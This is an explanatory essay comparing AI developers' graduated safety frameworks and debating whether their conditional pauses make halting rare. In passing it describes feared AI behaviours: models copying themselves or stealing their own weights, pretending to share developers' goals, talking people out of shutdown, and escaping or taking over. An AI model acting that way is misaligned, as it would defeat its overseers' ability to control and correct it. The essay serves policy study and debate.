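# Do graduated AI safety levels turn stopping points into upgrade points?

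## What are AI safety levels, and what counts as stopping?

AI safety levels are graded sets of protective measures that an AI developer commits to applying as its models become more capable. They are part of a safety framework, a published policy on how the developer will handle catastrophic risks from its systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It modelled the levels loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous pathogens. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Developers wrote the early frameworks voluntarily, but by the time Anthropic (2026) explained a rewrite of its RSP, California, New York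 and the European Union had begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework.

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In METR's definition, quoted by the introductory site AISafety.info, a responsible scaling policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue "until protective measures improve". Much of the later dispute is about the word "until". Critics hold that under such a rule, developers respond to each new danger by adding protections and continuing, so that halting becomes the exception. Defenders answer that the rule is meant to pause development until the protections are ready.

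### The if-then commitment

The frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, safeguard Y will be in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from May of that year, sets capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger stronger safeguards. One is the ability to help a person with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. (The same threshold covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.) Such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass death, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve in step. To judge whether a model has reached the threshold, Anthropic compares what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to it against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have money and up to a year,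 but no specialist knowledge at the start.

The "then" half requires protection against misuse by customers and against theft. To prevent misuse, Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate programs that screen questions and answers, and watches for attempts to get round both. It must also have testers attack the whole system, and show that people with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get consistent help from it. Theft matters because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves, can run the model without the developer's filters. Anthropic's security therefore has to withstand criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies, though not a state programme that singles the company out. Anthropic expected the work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

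It is often hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its makers can measure how well it answers questions about virology, but they can't settle the matter by giving it to biology graduates who want to cause harm. Anthropic therefore requires its staff to make the case that a model falls well short of the threshold. If they cannot, the company applies the next level's safeguards as a precaution ("precautionary activation"), without having found that the model crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.

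### Levels at three developers

An AI Safety Level, or ASL, is Anthropic's name for a numbered set of safeguards. Until October 2024 the term also referred to classes of models, so a chess program was an ASL-1 system and the Claude of 2023 was an ASL-2 system. Since then, "ASL-3" has meant a standard of protection, and separate capability thresholds have determined when it is required. Under the 2025 policy, the default was ASL-2, which included security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. A model that reached the bioweapon threshold required ASL-3.

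If a model could substantially help a moderately funded state weapons programme, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4, which it had not yet defined. In a separate series of thresholds for AI research, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. A model that dramatically accelerated AI progress required at least ASL-4 security. A series like this, in which each threshold requires stricter safeguards, is a ladder. Each time Anthropic moved up a level, it also had to check that the model did not already need the next one. The February 2026 rewrite kept the ASL-3 protections, but Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic stopped specifying the series of higher tiers.

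OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a High model gives meaningful help to a "novice" with basic relevant training who wants to create a known threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, or could carry out the whole process through connected laboratory equipment with no human involved. OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release it.

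The counterparts in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026), the April 2026 edition defines five of them, including one that covers help with weapons of mass destruction for people with low to medium resources. That edition also introduced lower Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm.

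### Training, internal use and release

"Stopping" can mean three things. A developer can stop training a model. It can stop using a finished or half-finished model inside the company, where staff and automated systems use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Or it can withhold the model from general release while training and internal use continue.

Each kind of halt addresses a different risk. Withholding a release protects against misuse by customers, but it doesn't prevent theft, because the weights are already on the company's machines. It also doesn't slow AI research, because an unreleased model can still do engineering work on the next one. Anthropic's 2025 policy separated these risks by treating ASL-3 security alone as enough to continue training a model that needed it, even if the protections against misuse were unfinished. The company could therefore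 be unable to release a model but still free to train a stronger one.

Two announcements from 2026 show that a company can stop one of these activities without stopping the others. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It had separately suspended many internal workloads that used Astra, an unreleased model, until engineers could move them into more secure computing environments.

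Anthropic's announcement at the end of November covered all three activities. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks and would try a 14-day wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. "Pause" in a headline can refer to any of these measures, which differ considerably in how much they burden the company and in what they prevent.

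### Pauses on paper and pauses in fact

A conditional pause is a halt that ends once the listed safeguards are in place. Under the 2025 policy, for example, if a model in training turned out to be as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause the run until it had that security and had established that it was sufficient. A stop rule forbids continuing and lists no safeguard that would lift the ban. In November 2026, more than a hundred protesters gathered at Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. They were asking for a stop rule, because better security would not have met their demand.

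Some provisions are harder to classify. In 2025, OpenAI committed to halting further development of any model that reached the Critical level until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is probably best understood as a conditional pause whose conditions OpenAI had yet to write. It resembled a stop rule when it was published because no such safeguards had been specified, but OpenAI could specify them itself.

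A hold, by contrast, is an actual delay or withholding of training, internal use or release, whatever its cause. It can happen without a clause requiring it. In a note on version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) made explicit that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it. Nolan reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the November delay as a proactive decision and not a response to any incident.

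The 2025 policy also allows the reverse case, a clause without a hold. Suppose Anthropic tests a new model in March and cannot rule out that it has reached the bioweapon threshold. If its engineers finished the ASL-3 filters and security in February, the company can release the model on the planned date after checking that it does not need the next level up. If they are running late, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, may approve interim measures that give the same assurance. These might include blocking answers on certain subjects, passing those questions to a weaker model, or moving the weights to an isolated network. In either case, the company can follow its policy at every step without delaying the release. Anthropic must withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem is security, only if no interim measure is adequate, and it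 wrote that these restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Williams and Freund call this an "escape clause" and conclude that all the policy's commitments were conditional in principle.

An unused pause clause is therefore hard to interpret. Anthropic hoped that making launches depend on safeguards would push its staff to build them in time. If it did, the absence of holds shows that the threat of delay worked. But there would also be no holds if the required safeguards were modest enough to finish on schedule anyway, or if managers had never seriously considered missing a launch. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence about what the safeguards required, how close the company came to delaying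 a launch, and what it did when a standard proved too hard to meet.

### The question

Whether graduated safety levels make a halt less likely depends on the alternative. They may well make a halt more likely than having no framework at all, because they at least specify a point at which to halt. Compared with a stop rule at the same threshold, they make a lasting halt less likely almost by definition, because they provide a way to end it and the stop rule does not. Neither comparison addresses the critics' main worry, which is that once a company has prepared for the next level, its staff respond to a dangerous capability by asking when the new safeguards will be ready, and no longer consider whether to go on at all.

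How careful a developer is and whether it stops are separate questions. A careful company might never halt because it finishes each set of safeguards months ahead, while a careless one might halt repeatedly after break-ins and accidents. Care also varies between companies and over time for reasons unrelated to safety levels, such as competition, money and the views of whoever is in charge. To credit or blame graduated levels for a decision, one has to show that the same people, under the same pressures, would have decided differently without them.

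The question also does not assume that halting is good. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants the field to slow down and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A reader who shares his view could accept all the critics' claims about graduated safety levels and count them in the levels' favour.

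## What did the first frameworks say about stopping?

All the early texts provided for some kind of halt, nearly always a pause until safeguards caught up. None named a capability at which a developer would stop however good its safeguards were. The texts differed a good deal in how firmly they committed anyone to pausing and in how hard it would have been to start again.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when the organisation was still called ARC Evals, described what a developer's policy should contain but was not binding. Anthropic had put version 1.0 of its RSP into effect a week earlier, with advice from ARC Evals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and aimed to implement it by early 2025. A few days later, sixteen companies agreed to the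 UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Text | What triggers a halt | What stops | What ends the halt | Who decides | Does any level forbid going on whatever the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, September 2023 | Capabilities that present protections cannot handle | Release, internal use or further development, depending on which protection is missing | Sufficient protections | The developer, open to outside scrutiny | No. For extreme capabilities, METR suggests an indefinite pause until protections are sufficient |
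| Anthropic, RSP 1.0, September 2023 | A warning test for the next level, if that level's safeguards are not ready | Training, release or both | The next level's definition and safeguards, or a finding that the test was too cautious | The board approves changes to the policy; the chief executive and security chief help decide whether to delete a model | No. ASL-4 and above have no settled definition |
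| OpenAI, December 2023 | High risk for release and Critical risk for development, whether measured or forecast | Release, or work that makes the model more capable | Safeguards that lower the remaining risk to Medium for release, or High for development | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | No. A model that stays at Critical cannot go on, but safeguards can lower its rating |
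| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | An early warning test, if safeguards are not ready | Release or development, unless the company adopts "additional protocols" | Appropriate safeguards | Nobody named | No |
| UK government, Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Risk that reaches a threshold the company has set | Development and release | Safeguards that keep the risk below the threshold | Each company | Only where no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold |

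### What would set off a pause

Anthropic made the clearest promise. In RSP 1.0 it committed to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to meet the safety procedures for the level concerned. "Scaling" covered any broad gain in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of its RSP.

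A pause that begins once a model is dangerous comes too late, because someone could already steal the weights. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give early warning. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training would have taken if nobody had improved the training techniques. It would test for the next level's capabilities after every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed for the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

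Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should trigger at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, finds nothing, and does not test again until 396. The model is still about a third short of the dangerous level, so there is some room to continue training while staff run the tests. This arithmetic depends on the buffer being right, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet determine the true upper limit of what a model can do.

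Anthropic deliberately set a low threshold for the warning about autonomous behaviour. It planned to give each model computing tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as breaking into a server built with security flaws or altering an open-source language model to misbehave on cue. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, since developers can probably improve a model that succeeds a tenth of the time. Passing half the tasks triggered the warning.

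Google DeepMind planned similar tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI planned to test more often, including after every doubling of effective compute or major algorithmic breakthrough, and also promised to act on forecasts. In one of its two worked examples, staff discover a much better way of prompting a model and project that a model still in training will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training until it has safeguards, although the model has not yet shown the dangerous ability. This is the earliest trigger in any of the five texts, but also the one most open to argument inside a company, because a forecast is easier to dispute than a test result.

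### What would stop

RSP 1.0 already separated the danger of possessing a model from the danger of using it. Training required measures against theft and, if the model was capable enough, against its escape. Without a second set of measures covering use, Anthropic could train a model but could not let customers or its own staff use it.

METR drew the same line in its example of a model that could help make biological weapons. If the developer can't prevent users from getting that help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't secure the weights, it should protect them as well as possible and not develop more models with such abilities until its security is good enough. For a model able to copy itself and acquire resources on its own, METR made the looser suggestion of confining it to extremely secure settings, pausing further development, or both.

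Anthropic also planned what to do if its tests failed to give warning. If a model passed the next level during training, staff would immediately lock down access to the weights, and a group including the chief executive and the head of information security would consider deleting them. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risk. It did not expect to withdraw such a model in most cases. In an emergency, it would instead rush to add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers.

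OpenAI's halt on development applied to work that made a model more capable but allowed safety work to continue. This is sensible, since a company that stopped all work on a dangerous model could not learn how to control it. But someone has to decide which work counts as safety work, and OpenAI offered no test for doing so.

Google DeepMind gave itself the most discretion. If a model triggered an early warning before safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols". Its example of such a protocol was a more precise early warning test, so it could respond to a warning with more testing and never pause. More testing can be reasonable, because a rough test may give a warning when a model is still far from the threshold. Whichever response it chose, the company's aim remained that no model should reach a Critical Capability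 Level without appropriate security, or be deployed at that level without appropriate protection against misuse.

### What would end a pause

Under RSP 1.0, Anthropic would pause training after a triggered test only if it lacked the next level's security measures. It would then investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If it already had the measures, it would switch them on and continue training.

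Anthropic could then resume training in two ways. If the model was not actually close to the next level, Anthropic would write new tests and update its policy before continuing. If it was close, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level in its policy and put that level's security measures in place. The company also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause. During a pause, it would build the missing protections, and customers would keep access to the models they already had.

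Anthropic wrote that its aim was to make it possible to use dangerous models safely, "not to prohibit development." It expected more capable models to bring larger benefits too, possibly including ways to prevent catastrophes.

OpenAI reached a similar result by rating each model's risk in four fields: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. It rated the risk in each field twice, once without safeguards and once with them, as Low, Medium, High, or Critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was Medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that rating was High or lower.

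A model that could enable someone with an introductory biology course to create a biological threat is first rated High. OpenAI can release it if the company trains it to refuse dangerous requests and repeated tests show that the remaining risk is Medium. Restricting the model to trusted customers could also count as a safeguard, so a "halt" on deployment might end with a narrower release.

It is harder to see how safeguards would lower a Critical rating for a model that can act on its own. The rating covered models that could do AI research without human help, which OpenAI feared could set off runaway self-improvement, and models that could steal their own weights under the company's current security. Better security could remove the second ground for the rating, but OpenAI did not explain what would bring a model that met the first back to High. It also required dependable evidence that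 a Critical model would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

In both of OpenAI's worked examples, staff find safeguards, and the company proceeds after tests and an outside audit confirm that they are sufficient. The first example concerns a newly trained model with High ability to persuade, and the second is the cybersecurity forecast. OpenAI wrote no example in which the safeguards fail. Elsewhere it called pausing a "last resort" that might prove necessary, and it asked its safety advisers to recommend safeguards that disrupted the business as little as possible without compromising safety. This is perhaps the best textual evidence for the critics' view that early frameworks treated continuing as the normal outcome.

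METR and Anthropic also described when a developer might continue without adequate safeguards. METR worried that cautious companies would slow down while careless ones raced ahead. It suggested that a developer could keep scaling if the risk from others was unacceptably high and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

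Anthropic's exception was narrower. It could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. RSP 1.0 made no such exception for ordinary competition. When Anthropic measured how much danger a model added, it excluded the effects of other companies' language models from the comparison, reasoning that a rival's dangerous product did not make its own acceptable.

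### Who would decide

None of these texts gave an outside body the power to order a halt. METR wanted outsiders to be able to verify that a developer kept its commitments, and expected voluntary policies to be insufficient without regulation. The Seoul signatories agreed to define their thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", but each company would still set its own thresholds.

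Anthropic tied the start of a pause to a test result, which in principle left managers little to decide. They had more discretion over how it ended, because someone had to judge whether a test had been too cautious, and RSP 1.0 did not assign that judgement to anyone. However, Anthropic had to update the policy before continuing on that ground. It also had to do so before training past the ASL-3 warning signs, because it first had to define ASL-4. Updates needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. A designated member of staff would also report to both bodies every quarter, noting any failure to carry out the policy.

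At OpenAI, a Preparedness team would assess the models and a Safety Advisory Group would recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone they chose, would then decide. The board could reverse the decision, but the advisory group could not delay it, and OpenAI stated explicitly that its leaders could act without the group. The company also planned yearly safety drills, partly to test how well its procedures would work under business pressure. Google DeepMind did not name who would choose between a hold and additional protocols.

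### Why Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined

RSP 1.0 fully defined ASL-2 and ASL-3, but it only sketched ASL-4 and included almost nothing about higher levels. Anthropic's reason was that the highest biosafety levels cover known pathogens, which laboratories can study, while the higher AI levels would cover systems that nobody had built. It compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it" and argued that rules written in 2023 would almost certainly not last and that experience with ASL-2 and ASL-3 models would probably change them.

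Anthropic's early guess was that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Or it might be able to survive and copy itself in the real world unless people made a concentrated effort to stop it, or its weights might greatly boost a malicious AI programme. Anthropic thought the safeguards might include outside audits, positive evidence that the model would not try to undermine safety measures, and security strong enough to make theft prohibitively costly even for a state. The security alone would probably need new research and several years of planning. Anthropic did not try to define still higher levels, which might cover systems that could automate science entirely or hold out against determined human resistance in the long term.

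RSP 1.0 made what it called an iterative commitment instead of defining ASL-4 and higher levels. Anthropic had to define ASL-4 and its warning tests before continuing to train a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. It would then define ASL-5 before training ASL-4 models, and so on. If a model had triggered the ASL-3 tests while ASL-4 was still undefined, Anthropic would therefore have had to stop training until it wrote the definition and tests.

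But writing a definition is much easier than building the safeguards it calls for, and Anthropic would write the definitions itself. The iterative commitment also meant that Anthropic would settle the rules for the most dangerous models only when it was close to having one and had the most to lose from a strict standard. Anthropic's argument about ignorance is a good reason to postpone the details of safeguards, but a less convincing reason to postpone every decision about where to stop. A company can commit in advance not to build a system that humans could not shut down, for example, without knowing what security such a system would need.

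Google DeepMind left a similar gap. It named a very advanced threshold, a model that could fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, and described several grades of security and of protection against misuse. But it had not yet matched those safeguards to the capability thresholds, and listed this as future work. The strictest grade of protection required high confidence that nobody could access a dangerous ability, and Google DeepMind described the technical means of achieving this as an open research problem. For a model that needed that grade, the framework would have required safeguards that did not exist.

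METR was the most direct about this situation. It thought that adequate protection against AI that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so quickly lead to such a danger, might require major advances in basic science, which might take a long and unpredictable time. It therefore suggested that a developer's policy might include a commitment to an "indefinite pause" until there had been enough progress. Anthropic credited METR with substantial advice, but did not include an indefinite pause for those capabilities in its first RSP.

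### Did the early frameworks lack a stop rule?

Taken strictly, the charge is correct. None of the three developers named a capability it would refuse to build regardless of safeguards, and METR did not ask them to. Even METR's indefinite pause had an end condition. Someone who believed in 2023 that no company, however secure, should automate AI research would have found no such commitment in these texts.

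The Seoul clause came closest. Its signatories promised, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below their thresholds. The words "at all" sound final, and the UK government highlighted the promise in its announcement. The clause also applied to companies that had not yet published a framework.

The condition makes the ban much less final. Suppose a company's new model exceeds its biological threshold, every filter the company has tried fails, and its engineers expect a working one in a year. On a strict reading, the company must not develop the model because safeguards cannot keep the risk down, but it can resume development a year later when the filter works. On a looser reading, the ban never applied, because an adequate safeguard was only delayed. Either way, the company can proceed once it has a safeguard that it judges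 sufficient. The thresholds are conditional too, since the signatories agreed to define them as points at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

The first frameworks did provide for halting development, not only for delaying product launches, so the charge is overstated if it means otherwise. RSP 1.0 required Anthropic to stop training, which goes further than postponing a release. It also included a procedure for considering whether to delete a model, and it committed Anthropic to keeping enough money to survive a pause. OpenAI prohibited further capability work on a model whose remaining risk was Critical. These clauses set no maximum length for a pause, and neither company could end one just by waiting.

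Some of the conditions might also have been very hard to meet. If a model had reached ASL-4 in 2024 and Anthropic had adopted the security it sketched in 2023, the company might have had to wait several years to continue. The main difference between such a pause and a stop would be that people could see how the pause might end. The ASL-3 rules had a similar effect on publishing weights. Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to let world-class experts attack it, probably for many dozens of hours on each subject, and they had to fail to get seriously dangerous help. Anthropic warned that passing this test might be difficult or impossible for a model if outsiders could download its weights and remove the safeguards.

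The early frameworks therefore had pause clauses of varying strength but no unconditional stop. Whether those clauses could ever have forced a company to halt is a separate dispute, which depends on how demanding the safeguards turned out to be. Within weeks, some of METR's readers raised a version of this problem. They worried that its text seemed to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could reliably achieve one. METR revised the text in October 2023 and noted that its own staff held differing views about pausing.

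### Explicit halts in 2025

Later frameworks used blunter language. In 2025, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at the Critical level in all three of its fields, although the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Meta (2025) labelled its highest threshold "Stop development". The threshold applied to a model that would uniquely enable an attack scenario potentially enough to cause a catastrophe, if Meta could not mitigate the risk. But the measures listed beside the label describe a conditional pause. Meta would stop work while it checked whether other barriers to the catastrophe remained. If none did, it would resume only once it had identified adequate safeguards. In the introduction to the successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta no longer uses the words "stop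 development" and refers readers to a table of measures. There, it says it would develop or deploy a model that contributes substantially to such a scenario when it has defined, implemented and validated the safeguards.

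## Does a ladder make halting the exception by design?

Under the early pause clauses, a developer that finishes its safeguards in time never has to pause. The designers of the first frameworks did not see this as a flaw. When Anthropic announced RSP 1.0, it acknowledged that the levels could force it to pause training temporarily, but presented them as an incentive to solve safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling". Amodei said more bluntly in an interview that the plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Adam Scholl quoted that remark in a reply to *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), a defence of such policies by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft RSP 1.0.

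Both sides therefore agree that developers with a ladder hope to halt rarely. The critics add that the design lets them avoid halting even when they should. Parts of this argument appeared in the autumn of 2023, mostly in comment threads on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where many AI safety researchers write. Put together, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each threshold comes with a list of safeguards, and a developer that has them may go on.
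2. The developer can prepare those safeguards before any of its models reaches the threshold.
3. The developer writes the list itself, and it judges whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.
4. Therefore, a developer halts only if it fails by its own measure.

Halts could still be common under this conclusion, since companies often miss their own deadlines. But if the premises hold, a model's danger alone never leads to a halt. A company with a very dangerous model continues if its safeguards are finished, while a company with a much less dangerous model has to stop if its safeguards are late.

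### Hubinger's case

Hubinger accepted the first premise and argued that it applies to any pause. Someone who wants a pause presumably has some idea what would end it, he reasoned, so they should ask developers to write that condition into their policies. He sympathised with people who wanted a permanent stop but thought it was not yet realistic. Even for them, he wrote, the best route would be a scaling policy with thresholds that were "essentially impossible to meet", so on his view a graduated policy can include a permanent stop.

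His case depends on the difference between capability evaluations and safety evaluations. A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself to other computers. A safety evaluation measures when a model would actually try, for instance whether it would ever attempt to talk people out of shutting it down. Hubinger thought developers could already do capability evaluations reliably, with careful engineering and some extra training to bring out a model's abilities. Nobody knew how to do safety evaluations, which he expected would require researchers to understand a model's internal workings well enough to rule out, say, that it was only pretending to share its developers' goals.

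He then described one way things could go well, though not as a forecast. Developers first commit to stop scaling when their models reach certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet particular targets for safety and security. While models are still fairly weak, developers rely mainly on capability tests to show that a model could not take control from humans even if it tried. For the higher levels, every policy states that nobody yet knows what evidence would show a model to be safe. Governments then turn the policies into binding regulation. Before models become capable of a takeover, researchers work out how to test whether a developer understands its model, and governments make those tests compulsory. A developer that reaches this point and can't pass has to stop scaling and move resources to interpretability, the study of how models work inside, until it can.

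Hubinger gave several reasons to prefer this route to a general call for a pause. Companies and governments could act on it immediately, whereas he thought pause campaigners were not asking for any particular policy. The strictest conditions would apply only to future models, and organisations give up potential value more readily than value they already have. People who doubted that language models would ever become dangerous could also sign up, because if they were right, the conditions would never apply. He also argued that once four-fifths of an industry has adopted a standard, governments find it easy to deal with the rest. Greg Colbourn, a reader who disagreed, replied that the campaigners' demand was clear: companies should stop building bigger AIs, and everyone could work out later whether and how to restart.

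Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute had organised an open letter that spring calling for a pause of at least six months, objected to the presumption that a pause would end. He argued that it might prove impossible to mitigate the risks of the next generation of systems, in which case nobody should build them. "Pause until it is safe" and "do not proceed unless it is safe" forbid the same things on any given day, but they lead a company to plan differently. A company following the first will probably budget for a delay, while one following the second also has to consider that the project may never resume.

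Hubinger's answer to the first premise depends most on the top of the ladder. He wanted policies to leave "an explicitly empty hole" there for safety evaluations that did not yet exist, partly because he feared that developers could easily game any test of understanding written in 2023. But the hole blocks scaling only if developers have to stop until those evaluations exist. RSP 1.0 was weaker, because Anthropic could fill the hole with its own definition of ASL-4 without waiting for a reliable test of what a model would try to do.

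In the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*, Joe Collman argued that a company that postpones its definitions gives the impression that it will choose the strongest measures it can achieve, whether or not they are sufficient. He wanted developers to write down very cautious defaults straight away, and to relax one only after outsiders had reviewed a compelling argument for doing so. He also complained that Anthropic had not explicitly mentioned that it might have to pause for years. In reply to Hubinger's worry about games, he said a policy could require a test of understanding before anyone knew how to build one, by stating what the test must achieve and naming independent researchers who would have to approve it. This seems a good answer, because the missing test would have been a real barrier if the company could not settle on one alone.

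By 2026, Hubinger no longer relied on the story. He commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), in which Holden Karnofsky explains the RSP rewrite he led. Hubinger noted that his own case had always depended on governments turning the policies into regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. Some governments required developers to publish frameworks by then, but Hubinger's story depended on governments enforcing the conditions for continuing.

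### Could the safeguards be late?

The second premise concerns how long safeguards take to build. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended it in October 2023. He argued that the ASL-3 security measures were an expensive checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it chose, and that they had nothing to do with how its models behaved. He would have called it a pause if Anthropic wanted to continue scaling and couldn't, but he could not picture that happening. He saw the checklist much as he saw OpenAI's promise to spend a substantial share of its computing power on alignment research while it trained its next model, which he thought it would be misleading to call a conditional pause.

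Hubinger replied that Anthropic had promised to have the security in place before it had an ASL-3 model, so the security requirements alone could force a pause if its models improved faster than its security. He conceded that this was a relatively weak commitment to stop scaling, because people already knew how to build security of this kind and Anthropic could always end such a pause with enough time and effort. He thought a weak commitment suited the risk, because a model that had only just reached ASL-3 would not be very dangerous if the company kept it to itself. Much would depend on how Anthropic defined ASL-4.

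In a related discussion, another participant defended these policies as conditional pauses "by design". On this view, a company that gets the standard in place soon enough doesn't need to pause, which gives it a reason to hurry. A critic accepted the definition but thought that if a company could easily meet the conditions, it was misleading to say it had specified when it would pause. The critic pointed out that Anthropic only had to publish a description of ASL-4 and its plans for it to satisfy the ASL-4 clause. The defender agreed that this part of the policy was an IOU.

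Habryka and Hubinger agreed to settle their disagreement with a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. The question was whether the security requirements in RSP 1.0 would lead Anthropic to stop scaling for a month or more, and the two would decide the answer by consensus. Traders put the chance at 35% early on and 11% later. These are rough guesses by a small number of people, but few of them seem to have shared Habryka's certainty or had much confidence in a pause. The question covered only security, so it left out any release that Anthropic might hold back because its filters were late.

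The second premise becomes less plausible higher up the ladder, because the safeguards may depend on scientific discoveries, which a company cannot schedule as it would the installation of locks and network controls. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic warned that ASL-4 might require methods of assurance that were still unsolved research problems, such as showing from a model's internal mechanisms that it was unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours.

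Karnofsky (2023) went further in *We're Not Ready*. He saw a risk of more than 10% that AI would transform the world within a few years, and did not think anyone could have sufficient protections in time. He wrote that information security alone might take years, and that nobody could predict when the breakthroughs needed to make sure AI systems do what people want would come, so even decades might not be enough. Karnofsky was then helping to get developers to adopt scaling policies, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.

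If everyone had shared his views, Karnofsky would have wanted a worldwide pause backed by regulation. The pause would end once people knew how to make some further progress at negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before they went beyond that point. He thought the world might reasonably spend decades either paused or alternating between small advances and pauses. This arrangement is also a ladder, in the sense that each advance depends on adequate protection. But halting would be a normal part of it, because Karnofsky set a much stricter standard than any company had and assumed that governments would enforce it everywhere. So the first premise does not make halts rare by itself. How often a developer halts depends on how fast its models reach new thresholds compared with how fast it can build what each one requires.

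### Who judges the models and the safeguards?

Defenders objected least to the third premise. They mostly accepted it and hoped governments would make it false. METR described the policies as a first step that concerned companies could take on their own. Hubinger wanted external auditors to stop developers from making their models look weaker than they were. Karnofsky wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the rules companies impose on themselves. The reason, according to Aguirre, is that a company that pauses until it believes its models are safe still faces the same competitive pressure, which pushes it both to avoid pausing and to resume quickly.

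Even an honest judge can be wrong about what a model can do. David Krueger, an AI researcher, challenged Hubinger's claim that developers can test capabilities reliably. Krueger argued that people keep discovering new ways to get more out of a model, and that a system combining a model with tools may be able to do far more than the model alone. Hubinger admitted that he had probably overstated his claim, but thought the problem was manageable. Developers could keep their largest models in-house, for example, or test for the abilities that would make such combinations work. He also thought that techniques like asking a model to reason step by step gave small gains compared with scaling. That view now looks wrong, because from late 2024 developers made large gains by training models to reason at length before answering.

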